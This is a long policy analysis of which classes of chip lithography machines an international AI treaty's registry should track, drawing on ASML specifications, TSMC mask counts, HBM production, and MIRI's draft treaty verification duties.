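# Which Lithography Tools an AI Treaty Registry Should Cover

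## Lithography tools, AI chips and the idea of a registry

Photolithography is the step in chipmaking that uses light to print circuit patterns on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon later cut into many chips. Only a handful of companies build these printing machines, and the best machines cost more than a large airliner. Every chip that trains or runs a large AI model has gone through such machines dozens of times.

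A treaty to limit AI development could include a registry of lithography machines. The parties would want to know how many AI chips exist and who is making more. Finished chips are small and easy to move, and plants make them by the million. The machines are far fewer and much harder to hide, so a registry could expose a state's undeclared chip production. Deciding which machines to register is difficult because, while the most advanced ones number in the hundreds, thousands of older ones print the less demanding layers of the same AI chips, as well as chips for cars, phones and washing machines.

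### How a scanner prints one layer

ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the Dutch toolmaker's annual report for 2025, describes the cycle that produces a single layer of a chip. The plant (a "fab") deposits a film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a substance that changes chemically where light strikes it. The lithography machine then projects the pattern onto the resist. The fab bakes and develops the resist to fix the pattern, then uses reactive gases to etch away the film wherever the resist leaves it bare. It may also bombard the wafer with ions to tune its electrical properties. Finally, it strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. ASML says that turning a bare wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

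Inside the machine, light passes through or bounces off a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, and the optics shrink the image, usually to a quarter of its size. In a scanner, the light forms a narrow slit. The mask and wafer slide past it in opposite directions until the image has covered one rectangular field, and then the stage moves the wafer to the next field. A stepper, the older design, holds both still and exposes the whole field at once. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* describes a scanner that has a field of 26 by 33 mm and finishes 295 wafers an hour, or about one every twelve seconds. A standard 300 mm wafer has about eighty times the area of such a field.

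A chip needs dozens of these cycles because it is a stack of layers. Transistors sit at the bottom, in the silicon. Above them are many levels of metal wiring, separated by insulator and joined by small vertical plugs called vias. A mask carries one flat pattern, so each level of transistor parts, wires or vias needs at least one mask and one pass through a scanner. The wires closest to the transistors are the finest. Those near the top carry power across the chip and can be many times wider, so older machines print them well. Engineers call the finest layers critical layers, and a fab saves its best scanners for them because of price. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* explains that older machines cost less to buy and maintain.

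### Resolution, pitch, node and overlay

One formula, the Rayleigh criterion, governs how small a feature a machine can print in a single exposure:

feature size = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The feature size is the machine's resolution, also called the critical dimension. The wavelength is that of the light source, and shorter wavelengths allow smaller features. The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus on the wafer. It equals the refractive index of the material between lens and wafer times the sine of half the cone's angle, so it cannot exceed 1 in air or about 1.44 in water. The last term, k1, is a number without units that accounts for everything else, including the shape of the illumination, the design of the mask and the quality of the resist. Process engineers can reduce k1, but its physical limit is 0.25 for dense rows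 of lines printed in one exposure.

Immersion ArF tools shine 193 nm light through water. Their highest NA is 1.35, so the wavelength divided by the NA is 143 nm. ASML quotes a resolution of 38 nm for the NXT:2050i, which implies a k1 of about 0.27. The resolution has almost no room to improve, since a k1 of 0.25 would give 36 nm.

For KrF, which uses 248 nm light, ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:870* lists an NA of up to 0.80 and a resolution of 110 nm. Since 248 / 0.80 is 310 nm, k1 is about 0.35, which leaves some room to lower it. If a fab reached the immersion tool's k1 of 0.27, the resolution would be about 84 nm, still more than twice as coarse as the immersion tool's. Better process work cannot move a machine from one class into the next in a single exposure. Finer features require multi-patterning, which builds one layer from several exposures or adds sidewall films to a single exposure.

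Pitch is the distance from one printed line to the next. The smallest pitch a machine can print in one exposure is twice its resolution, so a machine with a resolution of 38 nm can print 38 nm lines with 38 nm gaps, a pitch of 76 nm. Engineers can measure pitch on a finished chip, whereas a node, such as "7 nm" or "3 nm", is only the name of a generation of chip process. The number in a node's name can be much smaller than the pitch. Environmental Expert's *Model TWINSCAN NXE*, an equipment listing, gives one ASML machine a resolution of 13 nm and recommends it for the 5 nm and 3 nm nodes. The smallest pitch that machine can print in one exposure is 26 nm.

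Overlay is how far one printed layer lands from its proper place on the layer beneath, and it limits a machine independently of resolution. A via has to touch the wire under it, so if the wires are 38 nm wide and the machine places patterns to within 20 nm, some vias will sit half off their wires and the chip may fail, even if the image is sharp. Multi-patterning requires even more accurate overlay, because the separate exposures have to line up with each other within a single layer.

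Makers quote overlay in several ways, and the figures are not directly comparable. Single-machine overlay applies when one machine prints both layers, matched-machine overlay applies when two machines of the same kind print them, and on-product overlay is the figure for production wafers. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* gives 0.9 nm for single-machine overlay and 1.3 nm for matched-machine overlay. The figure is larger still when different classes of machine print the two layers. For example, the NXT:2050i matches ASML's EUV scanners to 2.5 nm on product.

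### The five tool classes

Lithography machines fall into five families, grouped mainly by their light source: EUV, ArF immersion, dry ArF, KrF and i-line. ASML's EUV machines generate extreme ultraviolet light from a tin plasma and steer it with mirrors, because glass lenses would absorb it. The next three families use argon fluoride (ArF) or krypton fluoride (KrF) lasers and together make up deep ultraviolet, or DUV. I-line machines use one of the wavelengths emitted by a mercury lamp. ASML also classes them as DUV, although their light has a longer wavelength.

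| Tool class | Wavelength | NA | Resolution, one exposure | Typical overlay | Wafers per hour | Average price, 2025 | Makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, standard | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 13 nm | about 1 nm (matched) | 220 | €237m | ASML |
| EUV, High-NA | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8 nm | about 1 nm (estimate) | 175 | €289m | ASML |
| Immersion ArF | 193 nm, through water | 1.35 | 38 nm | 1.3 nm (matched) | 295 | €79m | ASML, Nikon |
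| Dry ArF | 193 nm | 0.93 | 65 nm | under 4.5 nm (on product) | over 300 | €27m | ASML, Nikon, SMEE |
| KrF | 248 nm | 0.80 | 110 nm | several nm (estimate) | 400 | €13m | ASML, Nikon, Canon, SMEE |
| i-line | 365 nm | 0.65 | 220 nm | 20 nm | 220 | €6m | ASML, Nikon, Canon, SMEE |

The specifications are ASML's because it is the only company with machines in every class. Nikon and Canon are its Japanese rivals, and SMEE (Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment) is the main Chinese maker.

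Sources differ on two entries for the NXE:3800E, the current standard EUV machine. ASML's chief executive gives its throughput as 230 wafers an hour, while the company's product description gives 220. Van Gerven's *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* reports an overlay of 0.9 nm, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond* reports less than 1.1 nm. The High-NA resolution comes from ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE*, which advertises features 1.7 times smaller than on the standard machines, as the formula predicts when NA rises from 0.33 to 0.55. Immersion tools reach 38 nm only with illumination that favours lines running in one direction; otherwise their limit is 40 nm.

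The dry ArF row combines the resolution of the XT:1460K with the speed and overlay given in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1470*. The KrF speed is that of the newest model, given in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:870B*, and the KrF overlay is an estimate based on the mechanical platform that KrF machines now share with the NXT:1470. The i-line optics and speed come from ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:400L DUV lithography system* and are for a machine with the optional high-resolution equipment. Without it, the machine's resolution is 280 or 350 nm. All the speeds are rated at a particular dose of light, so a fab whose resist needs more light will process fewer wafers per hour.

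The prices in the table are averages, calculated by dividing the revenue ASML (2025) reports for each class of system by the number of units sold. A standard EUV machine sells for about forty times as much as an i-line one. The averages include refurbished machines as well as new ones. Of the 327 lithography systems that ASML (2026) reports selling in 2025, 27 were used. If those were mostly older types, as seems likely, a new KrF or i-line machine costs more than the average in the table.

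A class also covers a wider range of machines than one row can show. *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography* (2007) describes an immersion scanner with the same NA as today's, 1.35, and a slightly better claimed resolution, 36.5 nm. Its single-machine overlay was 4.6 nm, five times the NXT:2100i's error, and it processed 131 wafers an hour. The lens limit hasn't changed since then, and progress has come from mechanics and software. Raaijmakers reports in the trade magazine *Bits&Chips* that overlay fell from 3 nm on the platform ASML launched in 2010 to 1.4 nm on a model about eight years newer, while speed rose from 175 to 275 wafers an hour.

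Machines can also change after they leave the factory. ASML says its upgrade packages can bring any NXT-series immersion scanner up to the latest technology, and in 2025 it upgraded EUV machines already in customers' fabs. So two immersion scanners with the same wavelength of light and the same lens aperture can differ greatly in what they contribute to an advanced chip, and that difference can change after installation.

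### What an AI accelerator contains

The "AI chip" relevant to a treaty is a package of several chips, which engineers call an accelerator. Nvidia's H100 is a typical example, and analysts use its computing capacity as a unit for counting AI hardware.

The processor die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, sits at the centre. The H100's die measures about 814 mm², close to the 858 mm² that a scanner can expose in one field, so designers could not make it much bigger without splitting it in two. The die is the part that most needs the finest layers, and the H100's comes from a 5 nm-generation process, which relies on EUV.

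Several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor. Each stack consists of eight or more thin memory dies joined by vertical connections through the silicon. Without this memory, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. The dies are a form of DRAM, ordinary working memory, and come from other companies' fabs, nearly all from those of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. According to ASML, memory makers too have been adopting more EUV as the cost of each exposure has fallen.

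The processor and memory sit side by side on an interposer, a wiring layer that carries thousands of connections between them, far more than a circuit board could. The interposer's wires are coarse by chip standards. Tom's Hardware's *ASML launches revolutionary lithography scanner for advanced 3D packaging* describes the XT:260, an i-line machine for this kind of work with a resolution of 400 nm and an overlay of 35 nm, and names TSMC's CoWoS among the packaging technologies it suits. CoWoS is the process that assembles the H100. An interposer has to be larger than the dies it carries, and the XT:260's lens shrinks the mask image only by half, so each exposure covers a larger area.

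Making an accelerator therefore requires machines from both ends of the table, in fabs owned by different companies and often in different countries.

### What a registry would record

A registry of lithography tools would list each machine's maker, model, serial number, class, owner and building. It would also need to record upgrades, since they change what a machine can do, and every sale, move and scrapping. A more intrusive version could also log each machine's use. Some machines already record the raw data for this. For one form of light-source maintenance, ASML bills customers monthly by the number of light pulses each source has fired.

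A registry looks workable because ASML is the only company in the world that sells EUV scanners, so a list of its deliveries would be a nearly complete list of such machines. A standard EUV scanner is about the size of a bus and needs a cleanroom and a large power supply. Lithography machines also last a long time, so an entry would stay relevant for decades. ASML estimates that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and it plans to support its PAS 5500 series, which dates from the early 1990s, until at least 2035. But a registry would also start with a backlog of decades, including machines that have changed hands more than once.

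Scanners also need expert servicing. Their makers send engineers to provide spare parts, adjustment and software, and even to relocate machines. ASML's *Financial performance* puts its 2025 income from service and upgrades at €8.2 billion, a quarter of all sales. That figure includes upgrades, so it overstates how much customers depend on maintenance. A maker that visits its machines regularly can notice when one has moved or gone missing, and it can make an undeclared machine hard to run by withholding parts.

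Both advantages are weaker for the tools near the bottom of the table. Four companies make i-line machines, and fabs can sell their old ones to each other without involving the maker. ASML has had to redesign obsolete electronics and reverse-engineer some parts of its own machines to keep the PAS 5500 running. A determined owner with good engineers might be able to do some of that work without ASML.

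## What it means for a treaty to cover a tool class

"Covering" a lithography machine could mean anything from only listing it to stationing inspectors beside it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt work on AI far smarter than humans. The draft sets out the duties of AI chip owners in detail but gives much less detail about the duties of lithography machine owners. Drafters have at least five duties to choose from, and they can impose each one separately.

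### Five duties

The lightest duty is declaration, which means each state reports how many machines of a class it has and which plants they are in. Owners already know this, and makers' sales records offer a rough check, so a treaty could require it even for thousands of machines. But a state that wants a secret fab will leave that fab's machines off the list.

Individual identification adds a serial number to each entry, so inspectors can test the list by sampling. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how this could work for AI chips. Inspectors pick identifiers at random from those a site has declared, the operator presents the chips, and the inspectors check that they match. The same method would work for scanners. Suppose a state declares 1,000 machines and then moves 50 of them to a hidden plant. If inspectors ask to see 60 chosen at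 random, the chance that all 60 are in place is about 0.95 to the power of 60, or 5%. Sampling can't reveal a machine that the state never declared, though, which is a bigger problem for the older classes because their machines have been resold for decades.

A treaty can also require periodic inspections. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors count a fab's lithography machines, or measure its floor area, to estimate the maximum number of chips it can make. They add that inspectors who found an EUV scanner would know what kind of chip the site can produce. Visits may have to be rare. New START, the nuclear arms treaty they cite as a precedent, allowed only 18 on-site inspections a year.

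Continuous monitoring fills the gaps between visits. Baker describes instruments on chip-making machines, or on their power supply, that would record the machines' output, along with permanent checks on everything that leaves the site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, already works this way. According to Scher and colleagues, it has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. Covering each older scanner with even one camera would take more cameras than that.

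Finally, a treaty can bar owners from selling or moving a machine without approval. This stops a country from building up chip production without the other parties' consent, though it doesn't reveal how the machine is used. The requirement would affect a small number of large EUV sales, but it would apply every time one maker of car chips sold an old i-line stepper to another.

Whether the treaty should cover i-line machines depends on what coverage requires. Declaring them is mostly paperwork, but monitoring them continuously would mean putting instruments in fabs that have never made an AI chip.

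### Hidden output, hidden machines and hidden fabs

The duties a treaty should attach to a tool class depend on how a state might cheat. A fab could declare all its machines but under-report what they make, or run undeclared machines in a declared building. The state could also build an entire fab in secret.

Baker proposes countermeasures for each of these. Production instruments and checks on purchases of materials would expose under-reporting. To find undeclared machines in a known fab, inspectors would search the site and check its layout for secret rooms. These measures would not find a secret fab, so he also proposes using satellites, the sales records of companies that supply fabs, and "challenge" inspections, which one state can request when it suspects another. He presents the scheme as an illustration of what is possible, not as a policy recommendation.

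Nuclear history suggests that secret fabs would be the hardest to detect. Baker reports that the IAEA's earlier system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. He counts four states where the agency investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it did so mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence services. In Iraq, it had special powers after the Gulf War. Almost all of this evidence comes from states that had not accepted the agency's stronger inspection rules, so it may make detection look harder than it would be under those rules.

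Another weakness of challenge inspections in the MIRI draft (Scher et al.) is that either the United States or China could block one on its own soil. An inspection needs consensus approval from the treaty's Executive Council, whose initial members are those two countries. If an inspection did go ahead, the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, which is too little time to empty a fab of bus-sized machines.

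A registry can still help find a secret fab, because the fab has to get its machines from somewhere. Where sales records are good, inspectors can compare them with the registry, and a machine that was sold but never registered could be in a secret fab.

### What the proposals say about lithography

Scher and colleagues define "AI chip manufacturing equipment" as equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips. They list lithography first among their examples and don't restrict it to any tool class. Read literally, the definition includes the older scanners that print an accelerator's coarse layers and even the packaging tools that join its parts. The draft also defines "advanced computer chips" as those made on processes at least as advanced as the 28 nm node. Fabs can make 28 nm chips with immersion scanners and no EUV.

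The definition covers thousands of scanners, but the only lithography machines that Scher and colleagues name when they explain where monitoring might begin are EUV scanners, of which there are a few hundred. They suggest monitoring the production of HBM and processor dies and later steps, such as packaging and testing, "along with key inputs such as EUV lithography machines". They call this "a good start" based on today's bottlenecks and leave the full equipment list to an annex.

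Much depends on that annex, because the draft has different transfer rules for different equipment:

| What the machine counts as | Sale within or between member states | Sale to a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip manufacturing equipment | Needs consensus of the Executive Council | Presumption of denial |
| Other equipment for advanced chips (28 nm or better) | Unrestricted | Needs authorisation and tracking |
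| Equipment for older chips only | No rule | No rule |

An immersion scanner could belong in either of the top two rows. If "used to fabricate AI chips" refers to a machine's current use, its status depends on the fab it is in. A plant that makes AI chips would need approval from both the United States and China to sell its scanner, while a plant that makes phone chips could sell the same model freely to a buyer in another member state. That buyer could then use it to make AI chips. If the phrase refers to what a machine could be used for, the strict rule applies to almost every scanner in service, and the Council would have to agree on each resale of an old stepper.

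Scher and colleagues are stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a fab can keep making new ones. They worry that a country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave. A departing state would therefore have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. With the line at 28 nm, the state would lose many fabs unrelated to AI.

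An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), gives a clearer reason for starting with EUV. Scher and Thiergart put the number of facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. They argue that such a narrow supply chain lets states track critical components such as EUV machines, which would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production "for years". They also propose registering key production facilities, monitoring fabs continuously and using shared export controls on equipment to limit the number of countries involved. The "for years" estimate is a judgement that they say depends on how much the monitoring covers and on whether other ways of making chips become viable. They worry that highly capable AI could help someone find such a method.

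Baker's wording is broader but no more specific. In his scheme, states declare the location, specifications and identifiers of AI chips and "of the machines that make them", but he says that which equipment needs monitoring is an open question. The machine count that Wasil and colleagues propose depends on which equipment is included. If inspectors count only EUV scanners, a fab without any will appear unable to make AI chips, even if its immersion scanners can make them.

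### The case for a short list and the case for a long one

The arguments for covering a tool class rest on four premises:

1. Fabs need the class to make AI chips.
2. Nothing else can do its job.
3. A hidden group of such tools could make a dangerous number of AI chips.
4. The class is small enough to inspect.

The case for an EUV-only registry depends on all four conditions holding for EUV, but the two most important are that AI chips need EUV and that nothing can replace it. If both are true, a secret fab without EUV can't make AI chips, however many older scanners it has, and the treaty can ignore those scanners. The small number of EUV machines makes the registry cheap to run and easy for inspectors to check, but the registry is of little use if a fab can make AI chips without them.

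If AI chips need both EUV and KrF machines, a treaty can stop their production by controlling EUV machines alone. Similarly, someone who controls all the engines can stop car production without counting tyres. The simplest argument for registering every class, that AI chips also pass through older machines, is therefore not enough.

A registry can block secret production if every combination of tools that can make AI chips includes at least one listed class, and the treaty's duties keep that class out of secret fabs. An EUV-only list fails if some combination without EUV works. For example, if immersion scanners can print the finest layers through multi-patterning, the list must also include immersion scanners, but it still doesn't have to include i-line.

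Supporters of a broad registry therefore have to show either that a hidden group of older tools could make a dangerous number of chips without any EUV scanner, or that some EUV scanners are likely to escape the registry, so that a second barrier is justified. In either case, inspectors must be able to handle thousands of machines. Substitutes are less of a problem for a broad registry. A state without i-line machines could usually print the same coarse layers on KrF scanners, at greater expense, but a registry of every class would list those scanners too. Supporters need only show that no equipment outside the registry could do the work.

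The draft by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances AI chip fabrication, which would slow the search for substitutes for EUV. But a state already building a secret fab would have little reason to obey the restriction.

Whether a tool class is small enough to inspect depends on what the treaty requires as well as on the number of machines. Thousands of i-line machines may be few enough to declare but far too many to monitor continuously. A treaty could set different requirements for different classes, much as the chemical weapons inspectorate varies its inspections by a chemical's risk.

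### How many hidden chips would be too many

Two useful thresholds for a "dangerous number" of chips are 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, counting everything a hidden plant produces before other states find it. The unit measures computing capacity, so a fab whose chips run at a third of an H100's speed would need to make 30,000 of them to reach the lower threshold. It would also need to make them within a few years, before the earliest ones became obsolete.

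Scher and colleagues set a far lower limit for clusters. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or on one network, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. They chose 16 partly because 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), the total above which the draft bans training runs.

That limit would be useless for judging fabs, since the processors for 16 H100s take up only part of one wafer, and no registry of machines could rule out such a small output. The table compares the cluster limit with larger numbers of chips. The times and chances of detection come from Scher and colleagues, and the power figures assume 700 watts per H100.

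| H100-equivalents | Multiple of the cluster limit | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Power for the chips alone | Could other states find the data centre? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 2 years | 11 kW | Very difficult |
| 1,000 | about 60 | 12 days | 0.7 MW | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 625 | 1.2 days | 7 MW | Probably |
| 100,000 | 6,250 | under 3 hours | 70 MW | Hard to hide |

The lower yardstick, 10,000, is roughly the smallest data centre that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find. At the efficiency they assume, 10,000 H100s running for 100 days would perform about 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 85 times the draft's limit. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful AI systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP.

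At 100,000 chips, other methods would help the registry more, because a single data centre of that size is hard to hide. But a state could split the chips up. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. Only 20 such sites would hold 100,000 chips. They are also less confident about detection than the later MIRI draft: they think searching for data centres may work above 50,000 chips, and they would rather track the chips. If they are right, a state could hide 10,000 chips fairly easily once it had them, so the treaty would have to stop it from making them.

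The lower yardstick of 10,000 chips may still be too strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. As long as those chips stay hidden, a state that wants 10,000 more has easier options than building a secret fab. Drafters who expect to find most of the smuggled chips should design the registry around 10,000, but otherwise 100,000 is the more sensible target.

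## Which layers of an AI chip each tool class prints

Fabs normally use all five tool classes to make an AI accelerator, but they may not need all five. To help judge which are necessary, this section goes through the chip from bottom to top and describes what each class does.

### From the transistors to the pads

Fabs generally print each layer on the cheapest machine that can resolve its pitch and place it accurately enough. A single exposure can print pitches as fine as 26 nm with standard EUV, 76 nm with immersion, 130 nm with dry ArF, 220 nm with KrF and 440 nm with i-line.

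At ASML's average 2025 prices and rated speeds, each wafer per hour of exposure capacity costs about €1.1 million on EUV, €270,000 on immersion and €33,000 on KrF. The KrF figure is somewhat too low because it divides an average price by the newest model's speed, but KrF capacity is still far cheaper than the other two.

The table below lists the layers of TSMC's 5 nm generation, which is used to make the H100's processor. TSMC hasn't disclosed the pitches, so the table uses estimates from WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* and a conference report on the trade site SemiWiki. TSMC has described its use of EUV only in general terms. The tool classes in the other rows reflect common industry practice and may differ from TSMC's actual process.

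| Part of the chip | Approximate size at 5 nm | Usual tool class |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | 25–26 nm pitch | Immersion with sidewall films; EUV for some cuts |
| Implant masks | Openings of hundreds of nm | KrF, some ArF or i-line |
| Gates | 48–50 nm pitch | EUV |
| Contacts and lowest vias | Holes matched to the finest wires | EUV |
| Finest metal wires | 28–30 nm pitch | EUV |
| Middle metal wires | 76 nm pitch and above | Immersion, one exposure |
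| Upper metal wires | Hundreds of nm | Dry ArF or KrF |
| Power wires and pads | Micrometres | KrF or i-line |

Fins are thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current through each transistor. They have the tightest pitch on the chip, yet fabs can make them without EUV. Because fins are straight and evenly spaced, a fab can print lines at four times the final pitch on an immersion scanner, then use sidewall films to turn each line into four. Removing the unneeded pieces of fin is harder. SemiWiki describes a plan by the Belgian research centre imec in which the fins at 7 nm need quadruple patterning and a cut split over two exposures. The plan uses EUV to avoid almost all the masks that cut or block lines. TSMC's 2 nm generation replaces fins with stacked horizontal sheets.

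Gates switch the transistors on and off, and contacts connect them to the wires above. Both are too fine for a single immersion exposure. TSMC's 5 nm paper mentions an EUV-based gate process, according to James, a contributing editor at *Semiconductor Digest*. He estimates that without EUV, the finest metal layer, at a 30 nm pitch, would need either quadruple patterning or three exposures, plus a couple of cut masks. One EUV exposure replaces all of them. In an example from the paper, reproduced by SemiWiki, one EUV mask replaces five immersion masks.

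Implant layers are at the same level as the transistors but are much easier to print, because the mask only has to separate one group of transistors from another. The fab covers part of the wafer with resist and fires ions into the rest, so the resist has to be thick enough to stop the ions. KrF and i-line resists suit these layers well. EUV resists are thin and would stop few ions without an extra layer beneath them.

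Once the pitch of the wires reaches 76 nm, one immersion exposure is enough to print them, and dry ArF and KrF machines can print the wiring layers above that. The pads that connect the chip to its package are many micrometres across, far larger than the smallest feature an i-line machine can print.

The coarser layers also tolerate larger placement errors. Herman Boom, who runs ASML's DUV business, lists a matched-machine overlay of 6 nm for the NXT:870, a KrF scanner, in an investor presentation (*DUV 產品和商業機會*, 2024). That is about 40% of the width of the finest wires at the 5 nm node, but only 2% of the width of a 300 nm wire. Immersion layers next to EUV layers need much better placement, and the newest immersion model in the presentation matches ASML's EUV scanners to 1.5 nm. Boom describes the older NXT:1980 series, with an overlay of 2.5 nm, as suitable for "mid-critical" layers. A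 fab may therefore be unable to swap the two models freely.

### Mask counts for TSMC's processes

TSMC doesn't publish full mask counts, so most of the numbers below are estimates. A layer that needs multi-patterning can use several masks.

| Process | EUV masks | All masks | DUV masks, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 7 nm (N7) | 0 | 78–95 (estimate) | 78–95 |
| TSMC 7 nm with EUV (N7+) | 4–5 (estimate) | About 78 (estimate) | About 74 |
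| TSMC 5 nm (N5) | 11–15 (estimate) | 70–81 (estimate) | 55–70 |
| TSMC 3 nm, first version | 20–25 (estimate) | Not public | Unknown |
| TSMC 2 nm | Not public | Not public | Unknown |
| Samsung 2 nm, for comparison | High 20s (press report) | Not public | Unknown |

Much of the disagreement about mask totals comes from a single graph that TSMC showed at a 2019 conference. It gave the number of masks in each process relative to TSMC's 16 nm process, but not the absolute numbers, so analysts had to guess the 16 nm total and measure the bars. WikiChip Fuse assumes about 60 masks at 16 nm and reads the 7 nm bar as 1.45 times as high, which gives 87. SemiWiki's estimates of 78 masks at 7 nm and 70 at 5 nm imply only about 54 at 16 nm.

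AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* also assumes 60 masks at 16 nm, but estimates 90–95 for 7 nm and 75–80 for 5 nm. The design-software company Cadence estimates about 75 for 5 nm by eye. The agreement between these figures is weak evidence because they all depend on the same bars, but they all show fewer masks at 5 nm than at 7 nm.

The fall happened because TSMC replaced immersion masks with a smaller number of EUV masks. Its conference paper put the ratio at more than four to one, while SemiWiki reports that the presenter said more than three to one. WikiChip Fuse estimates that 5 nm would have needed 115 masks without EUV, compared with 81 with it. The related site WikiChip puts the number of EUV masks at 11 to 13. If TSMC used 12, they would have replaced about 46 immersion masks (the 34 saved plus 12), a ratio close to four to one.

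The EUV counts are more consistent. TSMC said that 5 nm had more than ten EUV layers. Van Gerven's *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature* gives up to four for N7+ and up to 14 for N5, while SemiWiki estimates about five and 15. For 3 nm, van Gerven reports that ASML's then chief executive expected over 20. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates about 25 for TSMC's first 3 nm version, which it says was expensive and hard to produce with good yields.

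Samsung's process is the nearest guide to the number of EUV layers at 2 nm. TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024) cites a Korean press report that Samsung's 3 nm node has 20 EUV layers and its 2 nm node will have somewhere in the high 20s. TSMC's 2 nm process could use a different number.

ASML's industry average is in the same range. *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending* (Harchandani, 2024) puts the average for logic chips at 7 nm or below at 19 to 21 EUV exposures in 2025, rising to 25 to 30 in 2030. The paper counts each High-NA exposure as two standard ones, so these figures can exceed the number of EUV masks.

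Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* claims that immersion scanners print most of the layers on every advanced chip. If so, a 5 nm process with 75 masks, 14 of them EUV, would use immersion for at least 38 and leave at most 23 for dry ArF, KrF and i-line combined. The article gives no layer counts, so the split among the DUV classes is uncertain.

The zero in the 7 nm row matters most for an EUV-only registry because it means that less capable AI chips can be made without EUV. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, came from TSMC's 7 nm generation. WikiChip Fuse says that TSMC used only DUV for that generation's main versions, N7 and N7P. TSMC therefore made large numbers of processors for training AI models without EUV. Since 5 nm, TSMC has used EUV for its leading AI processors because it requires fewer steps and allows finer patterns.

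### The memory dies

An accelerator's HBM depends less on EUV than its processor does. Harchandani estimates that DRAM wafers average five EUV exposures in 2025, about a quarter as many as logic wafers, and will average seven to ten in 2030. *ASML Investor Day takeaways* (Van Gerven, 2024) gives the same numbers but adds that the 2030 figure will be lower if memory makers adopt High-NA machines. These averages are for DRAM in general, but they should be a fair guide to HBM. ASML's Christophe Fouquet says that HBM doesn't change the trend much because "the device itself is very similar" (*ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, Insider Monkey, 2024).

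DRAM is easier to make without EUV because most of the die repeats one simple pattern. Each memory cell has a transistor and a capacitor, which stores one bit as charge. The cells form a dense grid, and fabs can make much of it by crossing sets of parallel lines. They can use sidewall films to make those lines finer than an immersion scanner could print directly. The control circuits around the grid are less regular and benefit less from this method. Fabs print coarser layers, such as implants and pads, on the same kinds of older machines that logic fabs use.

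The three main HBM makers adopted EUV at different times. Samsung and SK Hynix were using it for DRAM by 2021, and Samsung announced that year that its 14 nm DRAM had five EUV layers. Micron first used it in its 1-gamma generation, introduced in 2025. Micron made its HBM3E, the type of HBM in Nvidia's H200, on the earlier 1-beta process, which has no EUV layers. An accelerator can therefore contain memory dies made without EUV even if its processor was made with it.

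CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, relies on immersion scanners and multi-patterning because the Dutch government has blocked exports of EUV machines to China since 2019. Graphien, in *Litho World & Commerce* (2023), expected DRAM makers, including CXMT, to be able to advance several generations beyond 18 nm with these methods. Graphien is the pseudonym of a writer with decades of experience in the chip industry, and the article gives no detailed process data for CXMT. Micron has already sold HBM made without EUV, which is stronger evidence.

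HBM therefore weakens the case for an EUV-only registry in a different way from the A100. Even if a treaty stopped all undeclared use of EUV, a state could still make memory dies on immersion scanners, though it would also need a processor and a way to stack and connect the dies.

### Needed tools and telling tools

KrF and i-line machines print layers of nearly every chip, whether or not it is for AI. An inspector who finds one in a fab therefore learns very little about what the fab makes, even if the fab could not run without the machine.

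Fabs worldwide were expected to start about 11.2 million wafers a month in 2025, according to Harchandani's figures. Only 0.7 million (6%) were for logic at 7 nm or below, and many of these were for phones and computers. Another 1.7 million were for DRAM. Even if every fab in those two groups used EUV, only about a fifth of the world's wafers would involve it. The true share is lower because some of these fabs have no EUV.

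Immersion scanners are less specific to AI chips. Logic at 28 nm or below, DRAM and flash memory together made up 5.4 million wafers a month, or nearly half the total. Fabs in all three groups use immersion scanners, as do some that make slightly older logic chips. Finding an immersion scanner rules out many makers of simple chips but leaves many ordinary fabs, while finding a KrF or i-line machine rules out almost no chipmakers.

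Suppose that one in 50 fabs under suspicion makes AI chips, and that all the AI fabs and 95% of the others have KrF scanners. Finding a KrF scanner would then raise the chance that a fab makes AI chips from 2% to only 2.1%. If all the AI fabs but only 10% of the others have EUV scanners, finding one would raise the chance from 2% to 17%.

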